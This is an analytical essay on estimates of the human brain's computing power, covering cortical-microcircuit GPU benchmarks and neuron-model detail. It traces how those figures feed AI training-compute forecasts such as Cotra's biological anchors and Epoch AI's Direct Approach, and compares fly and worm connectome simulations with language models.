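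This estimate counts the card's peak capacity, which is about 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic. In 0.27 seconds the card could perform 2.2 × 10^13 FLOP. Multiplying by 330,000 gives about 7 × 10^18 FLOP/s.

The capacity figure is about 23,000 times the event count. A factor of six arises because the program also has to update the neurons. The remaining factor of about 4,000 is unused capacity, because the card spends most of its time on memory access, start-up delays and work other than floating-point arithmetic.

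The event count measures how many spikes the network delivers, while the capacity figure measures how much hardware is needed to simulate it. Running 330,000 copies of the microcircuit in real time would take about 90,000 of these cards, before allowing for any connections between them. Neither figure shows how much computation a brain needs to do its work, because the microcircuit performs no task.

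Other runs of the same network show that each reading depends on the machine. *Fast simulations of highly-connected spiking cortical models using GPUs* tested the network on two older Nvidia cards, using GeNN and a program called NeuronGPU.

 The table adds that 2020 paper's timings to the RTX 4090 result and scales each run to 10^14 synapses.

| Card and program | Seconds per biological second | Peak FLOP/s (32-bit) | Capacity figure | Event count |
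|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100, GeNN | 2.16 | 1.5 × 10^13 | 1.1 × 10^19 | 3 × 10^14 |
| V100, NeuronGPU | 1.64 | 1.5 × 10^13 | 8 × 10^18 | 3 × 10^14 |
| RTX 2080 Ti, NeuronGPU | 1.06 | 1.3 × 10^13 | 5 × 10^18 | 3 × 10^14 |
| RTX 4090, GeNN | 0.27 | 8.3 × 10^13 | 7 × 10^18 | 3 × 10^14 |

The capacity figures are close to each other because the GPUs are similar, not because the figures measure a property of the brain. All of these GPUs have far more arithmetic capacity than this network can use. Using a different program on the V100 changes the figure by about 30 per cent. Using a different number format changes it much more. Carlsmith lists the V100 at up to 10^14 FLOP/s, a peak it reaches only in lower precision, and with that value the NeuronGPU run gives 5 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The original SpiNNaker chip, which has no floating-point hardware, ran the same network in real time, so this method would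 put the brain's requirement at zero FLOP/s.

### Why the event count is not a second opinion

The event count of 3 × 10^14 falls inside Carlsmith's range and within a factor of about three of 10^15. It looks like support from an experiment, but the experiment contributed almost nothing to it. Scaling the microcircuit up means dividing by its number of synapses and multiplying by 10^14, so its own size cancels out:

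(10^14 / S_m) × (S_m × r) × 1 = 10^14 × r

S_m is the number of synapses in the microcircuit. The result does not depend on the card, the program or the running time. It is Carlsmith's formula with the low synapse count, one FLOP per event and a firing rate of 3.2 spikes a second, so it could have been worked out on paper. That firing rate is above both energy limits for the human brain. At Carlsmith's 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, the result would be 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP per second.

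The AI Impacts estimate also derives from a count of synaptic events, although it appears to be based on a measure of communication. Carlsmith reports that the group assumes 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses and 0.1 to 2 spikes a second. Multiplying the low values gives 0.18 × 10^14, and multiplying the high values gives 6.4 × 10^14, exactly the two ends of the group's range in traversed edges per second (TEPS).

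New papers still use the number. Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, adopts 10^16 FLOP/s for the brain, in line with reviews that count synaptic events as FLOP, and uses it to calculate how many brains' worth of computing the world's energy supply could support. Sharma presents it as a rough yardstick, uncertain by at least a factor of ten either way. Carlsmith points out that the older estimates are strongly correlated, and that if the basic approach is wrong, none of them is a good guide. For the same reason, a figure of 10^16 in one paper and 10^15 in another are not two independent measurements.

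Better independent evidence would have to start from what the brain achieves or from physical limits. The retina and heat estimates at least partly do this, but the retina estimates run from 10^12 to 10^20 and the heat limit is higher still, so they are too loose to confirm a range of 10^13 to 10^17.

### How much detail a model needs

Most of the remaining disagreement is about how to model the neuron. The table multiplies the compute per neuron for several models by the brain's 86 billion neurons, and leaves out the compute for synapses. The per-neuron figures for the simpler models come from Zanichelli and colleagues and from Sandberg, both of whom draw on Izhikevich's work. A Hodgkin–Huxley model calculates how ion channels open and close.

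| Neuron model | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 86 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | 4,000 to 40,000 | 3 × 10^14 to 3 × 10^15 |
| Izhikevich | 13,000 | 10^15 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley, one compartment | 1.2 million | 10^17 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley, five compartments | 6 million | 5 × 10^17 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley, 1,000 compartments | 1.2 billion | 10^20 |
| Deep network that imitates one neuron | About 10 billion | 10^21 |

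The last row contains the most striking argument for a high number. In 2020 David Beniaguev and colleagues trained deep neural networks to predict when a detailed model of a cortical neuron would fire, given its inputs. Carlsmith calculates that using such a network for every neuron could take about 10^21 FLOP/s. The model neuron is hard to predict partly because one type of receptor has long-lasting effects that depend on the voltage in the branches, so inputs interact before they reach the cell body.

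The result is good evidence that a cortical neuron can do more than add up its inputs, but weaker evidence about how much computation that takes. The network imitated a set of equations, and by the table's rough figures, solving Hodgkin–Huxley equations for 1,000 compartments would take about an eighth as much arithmetic as running the network. Including more types of ion channel would narrow that gap, but the experiment doesn't show that the network used as little arithmetic as possible. The neuron it imitated was also a model, and the brain's abilities may not require matching all of that neuron's responses.

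Fewer compartments may be enough. Zanichelli and colleagues write that two to five are thought to capture many of the interactions between a neuron's branches and its body, and they use five in the more complex of their two scenarios. Their source for the two-to-five range is Carlsmith's study, so their 2025 report does not add independent support. The 2025 simulation of the mouse cortex used hundreds of compartments per neuron. It showed that a supercomputer could run a model with that much detail, but it did not show that the detail is necessary.

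The computing power needed for learning is harder to estimate. Carlsmith calls learning a significant source of uncertainty, but expects it to need less computing power than ordinary signalling, partly because many of the processes involved are slow. Zenke and Gerstner measured a roughly threefold slowdown for a common learning rule, which is small compared with the other uncertainties, but real synapses may follow much more complicated rules. Both scenarios in the 2025 report leave out long-term learning, so a simulated brain built to those specifications could not form new memories.

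The first argument for lower numbers is that a process inside a cell can affect behaviour only by changing the signals the cell sends, so a model that gets the signals right may leave out any amount of chemistry. It may not need every neuron either, since neurons are noisy and many do similar things. Evolution also had to work with living cells and could not redesign the brain from scratch. In Sandberg's example, a person takes about an hour to sort a list of a thousand items, while a computer takes microseconds. An enormous number of synaptic events occur in the person's brain during that hour, but very few are necessary for the sorting.

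Counting parts can also overstate the computing power of a machine whose workings are fully known. The 6502, a processor in many early home computers, has about 3,500 transistors and completes fewer than half a million instructions a second at a clock speed of 1 megahertz. Counting one operation per transistor per clock cycle would give 3.5 billion operations a second, several thousand times the number of instructions it completes. The brain may not be wasteful in the same way, but we could not tell from a count of its synaptic events whether it is.

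Research on the fruit fly provides some evidence that simple neurons can reproduce parts of a real brain's activity. In 2024 a group at the University of California, Berkeley, used the fly's complete wiring diagram to build a model of its brain with simple neurons. When the researchers stimulated the model's taste neurons, the resulting activity matched recordings from real flies reasonably well. The model also reproduced a circuit for grooming. Schons cautions that most of the virtual brain was silent during the feeding test, and that the model did not fly, learn or court. The result therefore supports using simple neurons to model a few reflexes, but not the full range of a fly's behavior.

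Carlsmith finds the arguments that less than 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s is needed more compelling than the arguments that more is needed. That seems right for matching the brain's abilities, because the higher figures come from particular ways of copying neurons, and nobody has shown that methods using less compute fail. Figures of 10^18 or 10^22 FLOP/s could be reasonable for emulating a particular brain, because the model would also have to reproduce the brain's internal workings.

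An experiment could narrow the range. Larson suggested to Carlsmith that once a simulation of a simple nervous system works, researchers could simplify it step by step and see which details it can do without. Zanichelli and colleagues propose a similar programme in worms, fish larvae and fruit flies, starting with as much biological detail as possible. Schons thinks an accurate emulation of a brain with fewer than a million neurons could be three to eight years away.

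## From brain estimates to forecasts of AI training compute

An estimate of the brain's computing power shows, at best, how fast a computer would have to run to do what an adult brain does. Training compute also depends on how much experience a system needs to become competent, which the estimate doesn't measure. A system that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s and learns its task in a day uses about 9 × 10^19 FLOP. One that runs at the same speed but needs a thousand years of experience uses about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, more than 300,000 times as much.

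The best-known attempt to bridge this gap is Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). Carlsmith, her colleague at Open Philanthropy, had estimated the brain's FLOP/s for her. Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train a transformative AI (TAI), meaning a model whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. A model could reach the dangerous capabilities in company safety policies long before it was transformative in this sense.

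### Six anchors

A biological anchor is a quantity from biology that stands in for the unknown amount of training compute. Cotra used six anchors and weighted each by the probability that it describes the least compute needed with 2020 algorithms.

| Anchor | What it assumes | Median training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes about as much computation as a brain performs while growing up, adjusted upwards | 10^28 | 5% |
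| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network gets useful feedback within 1 to 1,000 seconds | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | The model has as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, and feedback takes years | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback takes between 17 minutes and 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback takes between 12 days and 32 years | 10^38 | 15% |
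| Evolution | Training takes as much computation as all animal brains have performed since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | No estimate | 10% |

The neural-network anchors have 65 per cent of the weight between them, and they use the brain estimate most directly. Cotra started from 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain and raised it to 10^16, on the grounds that human designs would probably be less efficient than evolved ones. Networks in 2020 performed a fairly predictable amount of computation per parameter, so a model running at that rate would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters, roughly as many as the brain has synapses. The training cost is then:

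C = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of FLOP the AI model performs per subjective second, which is the time it takes to process as much information as a person does in one second. P is the number of parameters. K × P^α is the number of training examples, where K is a constant and α is about 0.8, both estimated partly from existing networks. H is the effective horizon length, in subjective seconds. In a guide to the forecasting model, Epoch AI describes H as roughly the amount of data needed to tell whether a small change to the system has made it better or worse. This feedback comes almost at once for a model that predicts the next word, but might take years for one that learns to run a company.

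The effective horizon length, H, was Cotra's largest source of uncertainty, with plausible values from one second to several years. The three neural-network medians all start from the same brain estimate, but they differ by up to a factor of ten million because they assume different values of H.

The evolution anchor hardly uses the human brain. Cotra assumed that the average ancestor had the brain of a nematode, a tiny worm, which performs about 10^4 FLOP/s, and that about 10^21 such animals were alive at any time. Over 10^16 seconds of evolution, that comes to 10^41 FLOP.

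### The lifetime calculation

A person takes about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to grow from a baby into an adult at peak productivity. At 10^15 FLOP/s, the brain performs this much computation in that time:

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 s = 10^24 FLOP

This is the simplest way to turn a brain estimate into a training estimate, and all of the uncertainty in the rate carries over. Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s gives 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP. Starting the count at conception or stopping it at age 18 would make very little difference by comparison.

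Cotra did not think that 10^24 FLOP would be enough to train a transformative model. It was only ten times the compute used to train AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 program for the video game StarCraft II, so if it were enough, some company would probably have trained such a model already. AI systems also needed far more experience than people to learn. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, trained on about 100 human lifetimes' worth of reading, and AlphaStar trained on 10,000 lifetimes of play. Babies may also have a head start, because evolution has given them a feel for faces, objects and perhaps the structure of language.

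So Cotra multiplied the result by 1,000, a factor chosen "somewhat arbitrarily", then ruled out values below AlphaStar's compute and reduced the probability of those up to 10^27 FLOP. The adjusted median is about 10^28 FLOP, 10,000 times the original product, and Cotra gave even this version of the anchor a weight of only 5 per cent. Developers have since trained models with well over 10^24 FLOP without transforming the economy on that scale, which supports Cotra's doubts about the unadjusted figure.

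### From a requirement to a date

The second half of the model estimates when somebody could afford the training run. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) lists the main inputs. Cotra expected the most expensive run of 2025 to use $1 billion of compute, and spending to double every two years for some time afterwards. Epoch AI adds that spending could not exceed 1 per cent of the largest country's GDP. The price of computation would halve every two and a half years until it had fallen a millionfold. Algorithmic progress would halve the compute requirement every two to three and a half years, up to a limit that depended on the anchor.

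These assumptions gave an 8 per cent chance that the necessary compute would be affordable by 2030, 47 per cent by 2050 and 78 per cent by 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050. In a 2022 update, Cotra revised it to 2040.

Small changes to the growth rates add up over decades. Hadshar took forecasts from a 2022 tournament of superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, and put them into Cotra's model. The model's median forecast moved from 2050 to about 2090, mainly because the superforecasters' answers implied that spending would double only every 8.4 years. They also expected the largest training run of 2024 to cost $35 million, which was already too low when Hadshar wrote in 2023.

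### A hundredfold error in the brain estimate

None of these forecasters published a direct test of how much the brain estimate matters, but a simplified version of the model makes one easy. GPT-3 used roughly 10^23 FLOP in 2020, and the medium-horizon anchor requires 3 × 10^34. If effective compute (physical compute multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency) grows by a constant factor g each year, the gap closes in:

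t = log(3 × 10^34 / 10^23) / log g

By Cotra's rule of thumb, a model ten times as large needs about a hundred times as much training compute, because each training step takes ten times as much compute and the number of examples grows almost tenfold. A hundredfold error in the brain estimate therefore becomes a 10,000-fold error in the training requirement. The table shows the resulting dates for three growth rates. The first is the rate Cotra reportedly expected. The second raises only algorithmic progress, from 30 to 200 per cent a year, and the third is the total growth a later review found.

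| Brain estimate | g = 3.6 (algorithms improve 30% a year) | g = 8.3 (algorithms improve 200% a year) | g = 10.7 (observed growth) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 FLOP/s | 2033 | 2028 | 2027 |
| 10^15 FLOP/s | 2041 | 2032 | 2031 |
| 10^17 FLOP/s | 2048 | 2037 | 2035 |

At the growth rate Cotra expected, a hundredfold change in the brain estimate moves the forecast date by about seven years. Correcting the rate of algorithmic progress moves it by about eight. At the observed growth rate, the same hundredfold change moves the date by only about four years, because developers achieve each tenfold increase faster.

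For the lifetime anchor, a hundredfold change in the brain estimate changes training compute only a hundredfold, so the effect is half as large. For the evolution anchor, the same change has almost no effect.

The dates in the first column are earlier than Cotra's because the formula keeps growth constant, while growth in her model slows after 2025. From then on, the rates above combine to a factor of only about 2.5 a year. At that pace, a hundredfold error shifts the date by about ten years, or more once spending reaches its limit.

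### What had happened by 2026

In February 2026, *What Happened With Bio Anchors*, a post by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, compared the forecast with events. Effective compute had grown about 10.7-fold a year, while Alexander attributes a forecast of 3.6-fold to Cotra. Over five years, those rates compound to increases of about 140,000-fold and 600-fold.

Cotra's forecasts of spending and chip prices were fairly close, although the model left out a trend towards longer training runs. The largest error was in algorithmic progress, which Cotra had assumed would be about 30 per cent a year. Alexander puts it at about 200 per cent, meaning that each year's algorithms needed a third of the compute that the previous year's did. On these figures, algorithms account for roughly three-quarters of the model's underestimate of growth, measured on a logarithmic scale. Cotra had warned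 that this part of the model had received the least research.

The growth figures are less exact than they look. Epoch AI's trend estimates, on which the comparison is based, have put growth in the physical compute of frontier training runs at four to five times a year. With threefold algorithmic progress, combined growth would be 12 to 15 times a year, rather than 10.7. (The figure 3.6 is also Alexander's estimate of the actual yearly growth in physical compute.) The original forecast is still wrong with these higher figures.

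Alexander also discusses Tom Davidson's 2023 successor to Cotra's model, which accounts for AI speeding up AI research. According to Coefficient Giving's summary, Davidson estimated that AI that could automate all cognitive tasks would take 10,000 times more effective compute than AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of them, and that the largest training runs would probably cross that gap in about three years. Alexander reports that the model's date for human-level AI was originally 2043, and becomes 2030 when John Crox, another forecaster, puts in Epoch AI's growth figures.

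That account leaves out one of Crox's two changes to the model, which originally gave a date of about 2040. The new growth rates alone moved the date to late 2034. Crox also guessed that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5 per cent of AI research tasks, and on that basis cut the compute needed for full automation from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP. That change alone gave 2032. The two together gave late 2028, and scenarios that allowed for slower growth averaged about 2030. The correction therefore depends partly on a 5,000-fold cut in the compute requirement, which is based on a judgment about what current AI systems can do rather than on evidence about the brain.

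One forecaster kept all of Cotra's growth rates, replaced only the distribution of training requirements, and also got a median of about 2030. Since two quite different corrections to the model both produce the favoured date, reaching that date is not strong evidence for either correction.

Agreement with other forecasts also doesn't make a forecast right. Alexander notes that 2030 matches current opinion, but whether it does depends on whose opinion is used. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports a median of about 2033 on the forecasting site Metaculus, down from about 2070 in 2020, and a median of 2047 in a large 2023 survey of AI researchers. The questions also used different definitions.

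So far, only the half of the model about growth has been tested. The other half is a brain-based estimate of how much compute is enough for a transformative model, and nobody can score it until such a model exists. Alexander argues, however, that one part of it, the short-horizon anchor, has already proved too low, because AI systems can now do most tasks that take people seconds, and many that take hours, without being transformative.

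Alexander seems to confuse two meanings of "horizon". Cotra's horizon is the time a model waits for feedback during training, whereas the hours in his argument are the length of the tasks a trained model can complete. Developers trained these systems largely on predicting the next token, which gives feedback almost immediately. If that kind of training produces a model that can work for hours, it is evidence *for* the short-horizon anchor, which several researchers had already told Cotra was plausible.

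### How fast algorithms improve

Cotra's 30 per cent came mainly from one study of image recognition. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI found that by 2019 matching AlexNet, a landmark image classifier of 2012, took 44 times less compute. The compute required had halved about every 16 months, so efficiency had improved by 68 per cent a year. Cotra assumed a slower rate, reasoning that researchers can optimise directly for a benchmark but not for a transformative model that does not exist yet. Without that adjustment, the simplified calculation above would have given 2037 instead of 2041.

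Alexander explains the rest of the error by saying that matching AlexNet was an easy task on which researchers had already made the easiest gains, while progress at the frontier is faster. This may be partly right, but Hadshar cites a 2022 Epoch AI estimate, also for image classification, with a halving time of only nine months, or about 2.5-fold progress a year. Much of the gap between 68 and 200 per cent therefore seems to come from the data and the method of measurement, not from the difficulty of the task.

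For language models, Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI and elsewhere estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given performance halves about every eight months. That is a 2.8-fold efficiency gain per year, close to Alexander's figure. Their range was 5 to 14 months, or gains of 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold per year. At the slow end, with physical compute growing 3.6-fold a year, effective compute would grow about 6.5-fold a year instead of 10.7-fold.

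A deeper problem is that "effective compute" treats better algorithms as a multiplier that works equally well at every scale. In 2025 Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested this by removing innovations from small models one at a time. These explained less than a tenfold gain, although earlier work had estimated the total gain from 2012 to 2023 at about 22,000-fold. Most of the gain they could account for came from the switch to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage over the older design grows with the size of the training run.

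If that is right, part of what forecasters count as algorithmic progress results from spending more on compute. Progress would then slow if training runs stopped growing, and a small developer would benefit from it less than a large one. Forecasters who extrapolate compute and algorithmic progress separately would be too confident.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work on AI risk, rejected the whole method in a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. The brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody expected human-level AI to arrive as soon as computers could draw 20 watts. Brains and computers use energy so differently that one's consumption is no guide to the other's. Yudkowsky thinks the same is true of computation. A brain estimate would be informative only if AI designers got about as much out of each operation as evolution did, and he sees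 no reason to expect that.

Adding a training phase does not solve this. According to *Biological Anchors*, Alexander's 2022 account of the dispute on Astral Codex Ten, Yudkowsky grudgingly allowed that the right anchor for training lies somewhere between evolution, which is a blind search, and a childhood, in which a capable brain learns as much as it can from its experience. Those two anchors differ by a factor of 10^17. Yudkowsky also expected new methods to move AI from the evolution anchor towards the childhood one, so any forecast based on 2020 algorithms would give too late a date.

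Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy and so not a disinterested party, agreed with most of the specific criticisms but defended the exercise in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, whose title states its main point. Others argued that anyone who forecasts a date needs some view of the resources required, and that an imperfect explicit estimate is better than an unstated one.

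The defence works better for an upper bound than for a lower one. Evolution produced human intelligence, so a search on that scale might be enough to do so again, provided that somebody could also supply the environment in which evolution took place. Nothing comparable supports a lower bound. If the brain estimate is right, a child's brain learned with about 10^24 FLOP, but that is no reason to think a different system would need as much.

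By 2026 Alexander was willing to defend part of the model because no new paradigm had overturned it, progress had mostly come from more compute and better algorithms, and correcting a single growth rate brought the forecast close to current ones. In Alexander's view, the strange anchors did little harm because the highest and lowest cancelled out, leaving an average near the most plausible one. Alexander credited Yudkowsky with a different argument, that either deep learning would succeed quickly or researchers would find something better, and the date would be earlier than 2050 in both cases.

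Critics of this defence pointed out that averaging helps only if the separate guesses are any good. The product of five guesses, each off by a factor of two in a random direction, will typically be off by about five, which is why rough estimates often work. But if one of the guesses has no connection to the answer, neither does the product. The critics took an anchor in which worms do most of the computing as a sign that the process for choosing anchors had gone wrong. If it had, the remaining anchors would be suspect too, even if the extremes happened to cancel.

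The critics also disputed that there had been no new paradigm. Since 2024, developers have made large gains by letting models reason at length before answering, which uses extra compute at inference and not only in training. The critics saw this as exactly the kind of change that Yudkowsky had predicted. Alexander considers it real but too small to matter on a scale of twelve orders of magnitude. One respondent agreed with Alexander, arguing that the cost of long reasoning rises with every use and soon exceeds the cost of hiring a person, so it cannot replace many further tenfold increases in training compute.

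The critics have the stronger argument about the anchors. The parts of the model that have held up concern money, chips and algorithms, and they would be just as useful without any knowledge of the brain. But Yudkowsky's record is harder to judge than the critics suggest. His "sooner than 2050" looks right so far, but he offered no method that anyone could use to get a number.

### Forecasting without the brain

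Epoch AI's Direct Approach, published in 2023, replaces the brain with human text. It uses scaling laws, formulas that predict how a language model's loss (its average error in predicting the next token) falls as the model and its training data grow. A well-known one from DeepMind has this form:

L = E + A/P^0.34 + B/D^0.28

P is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and A and B are constants. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because human writing is not fully predictable. The excess loss, L − E, measures how far the model's predictions are from the real statistics of human writing.

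An ideal judge who had to decide whether a text came from a person or the model would gather evidence at about that rate with each token. To reach odds of R to 1, the judge would need roughly this many tokens:

n ≈ ln R / (L − E)

For example, an ideal judge would need about 90 tokens to reach odds of 100 to 1 with an excess loss of 0.05, and about 900 with an excess loss of 0.005. Human judges are less perceptive, so Epoch AI multiplies these lengths by an estimated factor.

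The forecast also assumes that a model can do a task, such as writing a scientific paper, if nobody can tell its work from an expert's over the length of the whole task. Working backwards through the scaling law gives the compute required. Epoch AI treats this figure as an upper bound, because a model might do excellent science while still being easy to recognise as a machine.

This avoids Yudkowsky's objection because it uses measurements of AI systems. But the answer is very sensitive to the exponents. With the exponents above and the best split of compute between parameters and data, the excess loss falls with about the 0.15th power of compute, so matching human text over ten times the length takes about three million times as much compute. If the power were 0.2, it would take 100,000 times as much compute. The uncertainty in this method is not obviously smaller than in a brain estimate.

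*Timelines to Transformative AI*, a review of such forecasts, points out that the Direct Approach and Cotra's model both rest on the scaling hypothesis, the idea that more compute and data will keep producing more capable systems. The Direct Approach also measures success by how well a model imitates human writing. Developers now also train models by rewarding correct answers to mathematics and programming problems, and a model can get better at those without its writing becoming harder to distinguish from a human's.

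## What simulated brains lack and how artificial networks differ

An AI model gets its abilities from training, and most of the brain networks simulated so far were never trained. The cortical microcircuit benchmark has random wiring, fixed weights and no task. Senk and colleagues note that their benchmark compares only the time and energy used by simulations that are accurate enough, while other benchmarks in brain-inspired computing measure how well a system solves a problem.

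### Size without learned structure

The microcircuit has about 300 million synapses but is specified by a short list of numbers, mainly one connection probability for each of the 64 pairings of its eight populations.

This is why a mean-field theory can leave out the connections. It replaces a neuron's thousands of separate inputs with their average and the typical size of their fluctuations, then finds firing rates that are consistent across all eight populations. Senk and colleagues cite one that reproduces the populations' average activity and correlations. Only the full simulation gives the complete distributions of these statistics, which matter to neuroscientists, but anyone who wanted just the averages could skip nearly all of the computation.

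A language model would stop working if its weights were averaged like this. Shuffling them within each layer would leave the parameter count and the FLOP per token unchanged, but the output would be gibberish. Neuron and synapse counts measure how much structure a network could hold. A random network holds almost none, so we can't learn from running one what a trained or evolved network of the same size could do.

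An experiment on the fruit fly comes close to testing this directly. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, turned the wiring diagram of one fly into a spiking network of 172,433 point neurons and 35.7 million synapses, and ran it inside a simulated body. Smells set the firing of the odour receptors, and the leg motor neurons moved the legs. Without any training, the simulated fly found its way around walls to 95 per cent of 32 odour sources. The researchers then rewired the network, giving every neuron different partners but keeping the number and signs of its connections. The rewired fly reached 18 per cent of the sources, and a random walk at the fly's speed reached 7 per cent.

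The two networks were the same size, but only one had evolved wiring. The microcircuit has eight times as many synapses as either network, yet it cannot find anything.

The model still differs greatly from a real fly. The researchers wrote the rules that link the network to the body by hand, and only seven of the 15 known pathways they tested behaved as they do in the animal. In real flies, 5 to 10 per cent of the Kenyon cells, which encode smells, respond to an odour. In the model, 68 per cent did, and nearly as many kept firing with no odour.

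Some of the more spectacular demonstrations depend little on the fly's wiring. After another fly connectome was released in 2026, people posted videos of "fly brains" playing the video games Beat Saber and Doom. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, looked for the source code and found that most of the demos did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber network had been overtrained on a single track and made little use of its visual input. Other people had trained an extra network on top of the connectome, and this network was flexible enough to have done the task by itself. Mineault also points out that wiring determines much of what a fly's brain does, whereas much more depends on learning in the mammalian cortex. Even a perfect wiring diagram might therefore explain less about a human brain than about a fly's.

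### The worm with 302 neurons

The worm *C. elegans* has so few neurons that the compute needed to simulate it is hardly a constraint. Even if each neuron were imitated by its own deep network, the most compute-intensive option in the earlier comparison, simulating the whole worm would take 3 × 10^12 FLOP/s, or 0.3 per cent of the peak capacity of one H100.

*Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (Rosen, Gaurav and Yi, 2026) describes a simulation of all 302 of the worm's neurons on one of Intel's neuromorphic chips. The chip ran 514 to 1,211 times faster than the usual software and drew a little over half the power. The researchers compared the chip's spikes and voltages with the software's, not with a living worm's, so the result doesn't show that the model is accurate. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, biologists think that only a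 few of the worm's neurons spike.

An essay in the magazine Asterisk describes attempts to simulate the worm since researchers mapped its connections in 1986. Two teams announced ambitious models in the late 1990s, but neither project really got started. In 2004 a group at Hiroshima University presented a virtual worm that responded to a poke on the head. Nobody had measured the electrical properties of the connections, so the group used machine learning to find values that produced the right response. In 2011 David Dalrymple, who was starting another project at MIT, wrote that it would be extremely surprising if the problem were still unsolved in 2020. Dalrymple gave up the project a year later, and the problem was still unsolved in 2025. The more recent BAAIWorm model reproduces the worm's zigzag crawl and some basic responses to its surroundings, but these are a small part of what real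 worms do, which includes learning, sleeping and searching for food.

A connectome leaves out the strength of each synapse and the electrical properties of each cell. For decades, researchers could measure these only by attaching electrodes to about three neurons at a time. Signals also travel outside the wiring, since the worm makes more than 300 neuropeptides, signalling molecules that can pass between cells that share no synapse. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment in which Randi and others stimulated neurons in the worm's head and measured how signals spread between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often took different routes from those the connectome predicted.

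Recordings of the worm's neural activity are also limited. One of the larger data sets covers about 60 moving worms for 16 minutes each, with around 150 neurons measured 1.7 times a second. Many different settings of a model can fit such a recording equally well, so researchers also need to stimulate neurons and see what changes. The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* notes that the existing data on molecules, wiring and activity come from different worms, so they are hard to combine in one model.

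### Two kinds of network

Schons compares language models to aeroplanes, which fly with jet engines and metal frames instead of feathers and muscles. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, illustrates how language models differ from brains. It stores 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them, its active parameters, for each token.

| | Human brain | DeepSeek-V3 |
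|---|---|---|
| Weights stored | 10^14 to 10^15 synapses | 6.7 × 10^11 parameters |
| Times per second that the network uses a weight, in total | 10^13 to 10^15 | 2 × 10^12, at 50 tokens a second |
| Words of experience | About 2 × 10^8 by age 20 | About 10^13 |
| How weights change | Mostly through signals at the synapse, throughout life | Gradient descent, during training |
| Copies that can share the same weights | None | As many as the hardware can run |

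The figure for a person's words assumes that someone hears or reads 30,000 a day for twenty years.

A brain uses a synapse only when a spike arrives, at most about once a second on average. A language model multiplies large matrices of weights by the numbers that represent each token, and it uses every active weight each time. GPUs are good at this because they can fetch a weight from memory once and apply it to hundreds of tokens. A spiking simulation does only one addition for each synapse it fetches, which is a large part of why it uses much less of a machine's peak capacity than a training run does. The number of GPUs a brain simulation uses is therefore a poor guide to how many an AI system with similar abilities would need.

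The two kinds of network also learn differently. In most models of learning in the brain, a synapse changes according to the activity of the two neurons it joins, sometimes with a chemical such as dopamine signalling success or failure. Minnick and colleagues added a rule of this type to their simulated fly. The rule weakened certain synapses when dopamine was present, and the fly began to avoid an odour it had previously approached.

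Gradient descent instead calculates, for every weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the error in the final output, then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. This calculation takes about twice as much arithmetic as running the network, which is why training needs 6 FLOP per parameter per token and inference needs 2. Local rules do not obviously need more compute, judging by the roughly threefold slowdown that Zenke and Gerstner measured. Gradient descent's advantage is that it adjusts every weight to serve one measurable goal. Developers have used it to train networks with hundreds of billions of parameters, but nobody has trained a spiking network to comparable abilities with a local rule. The brain presumably uses some such rule, but neuroscientists do not know it in enough detail to copy it.

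Artificial networks make up for slow learning by sharing weights. During training, thousands of chips process different pieces of text at once and combine their adjustments in one set of weights. A person learns from one stream of experience and can pass on what they learn only slowly, by speaking, writing or showing. DeepSeek-V3 learned from about 50,000 times as many words as a twenty-year-old has heard or read, and its main training phase took less than two months. Counting only words exaggerates the difference, because children also learn from sight, touch and movement.

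### The running cost of a language model

At 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token, a model with 37 billion active parameters that produces 50 tokens a second needs:

2 × 37 × 10^9 × 50 ≈ 3.7 × 10^12 FLOP/s

Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain, 10^15 FLOP/s, is about 270 times what the model needs to generate 50 tokens a second. The bottom of Carlsmith's range, 10^13 FLOP/s, is still nearly three times what it needs. People ordinarily speak at about three tokens a second, and at that rate the model would need only 2 × 10^11 FLOP/s.

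By late 2026 language models can write complex software, prove new theorems and work for hours as agents. The strongest may use many more active parameters than DeepSeek-V3, though their developers seldom publish the number. But a model with ten times as many would still run at 1/27 of Carlsmith's central figure. Much work that once required a highly educated person therefore seems to need much less arithmetic than the usual estimate for a whole brain.

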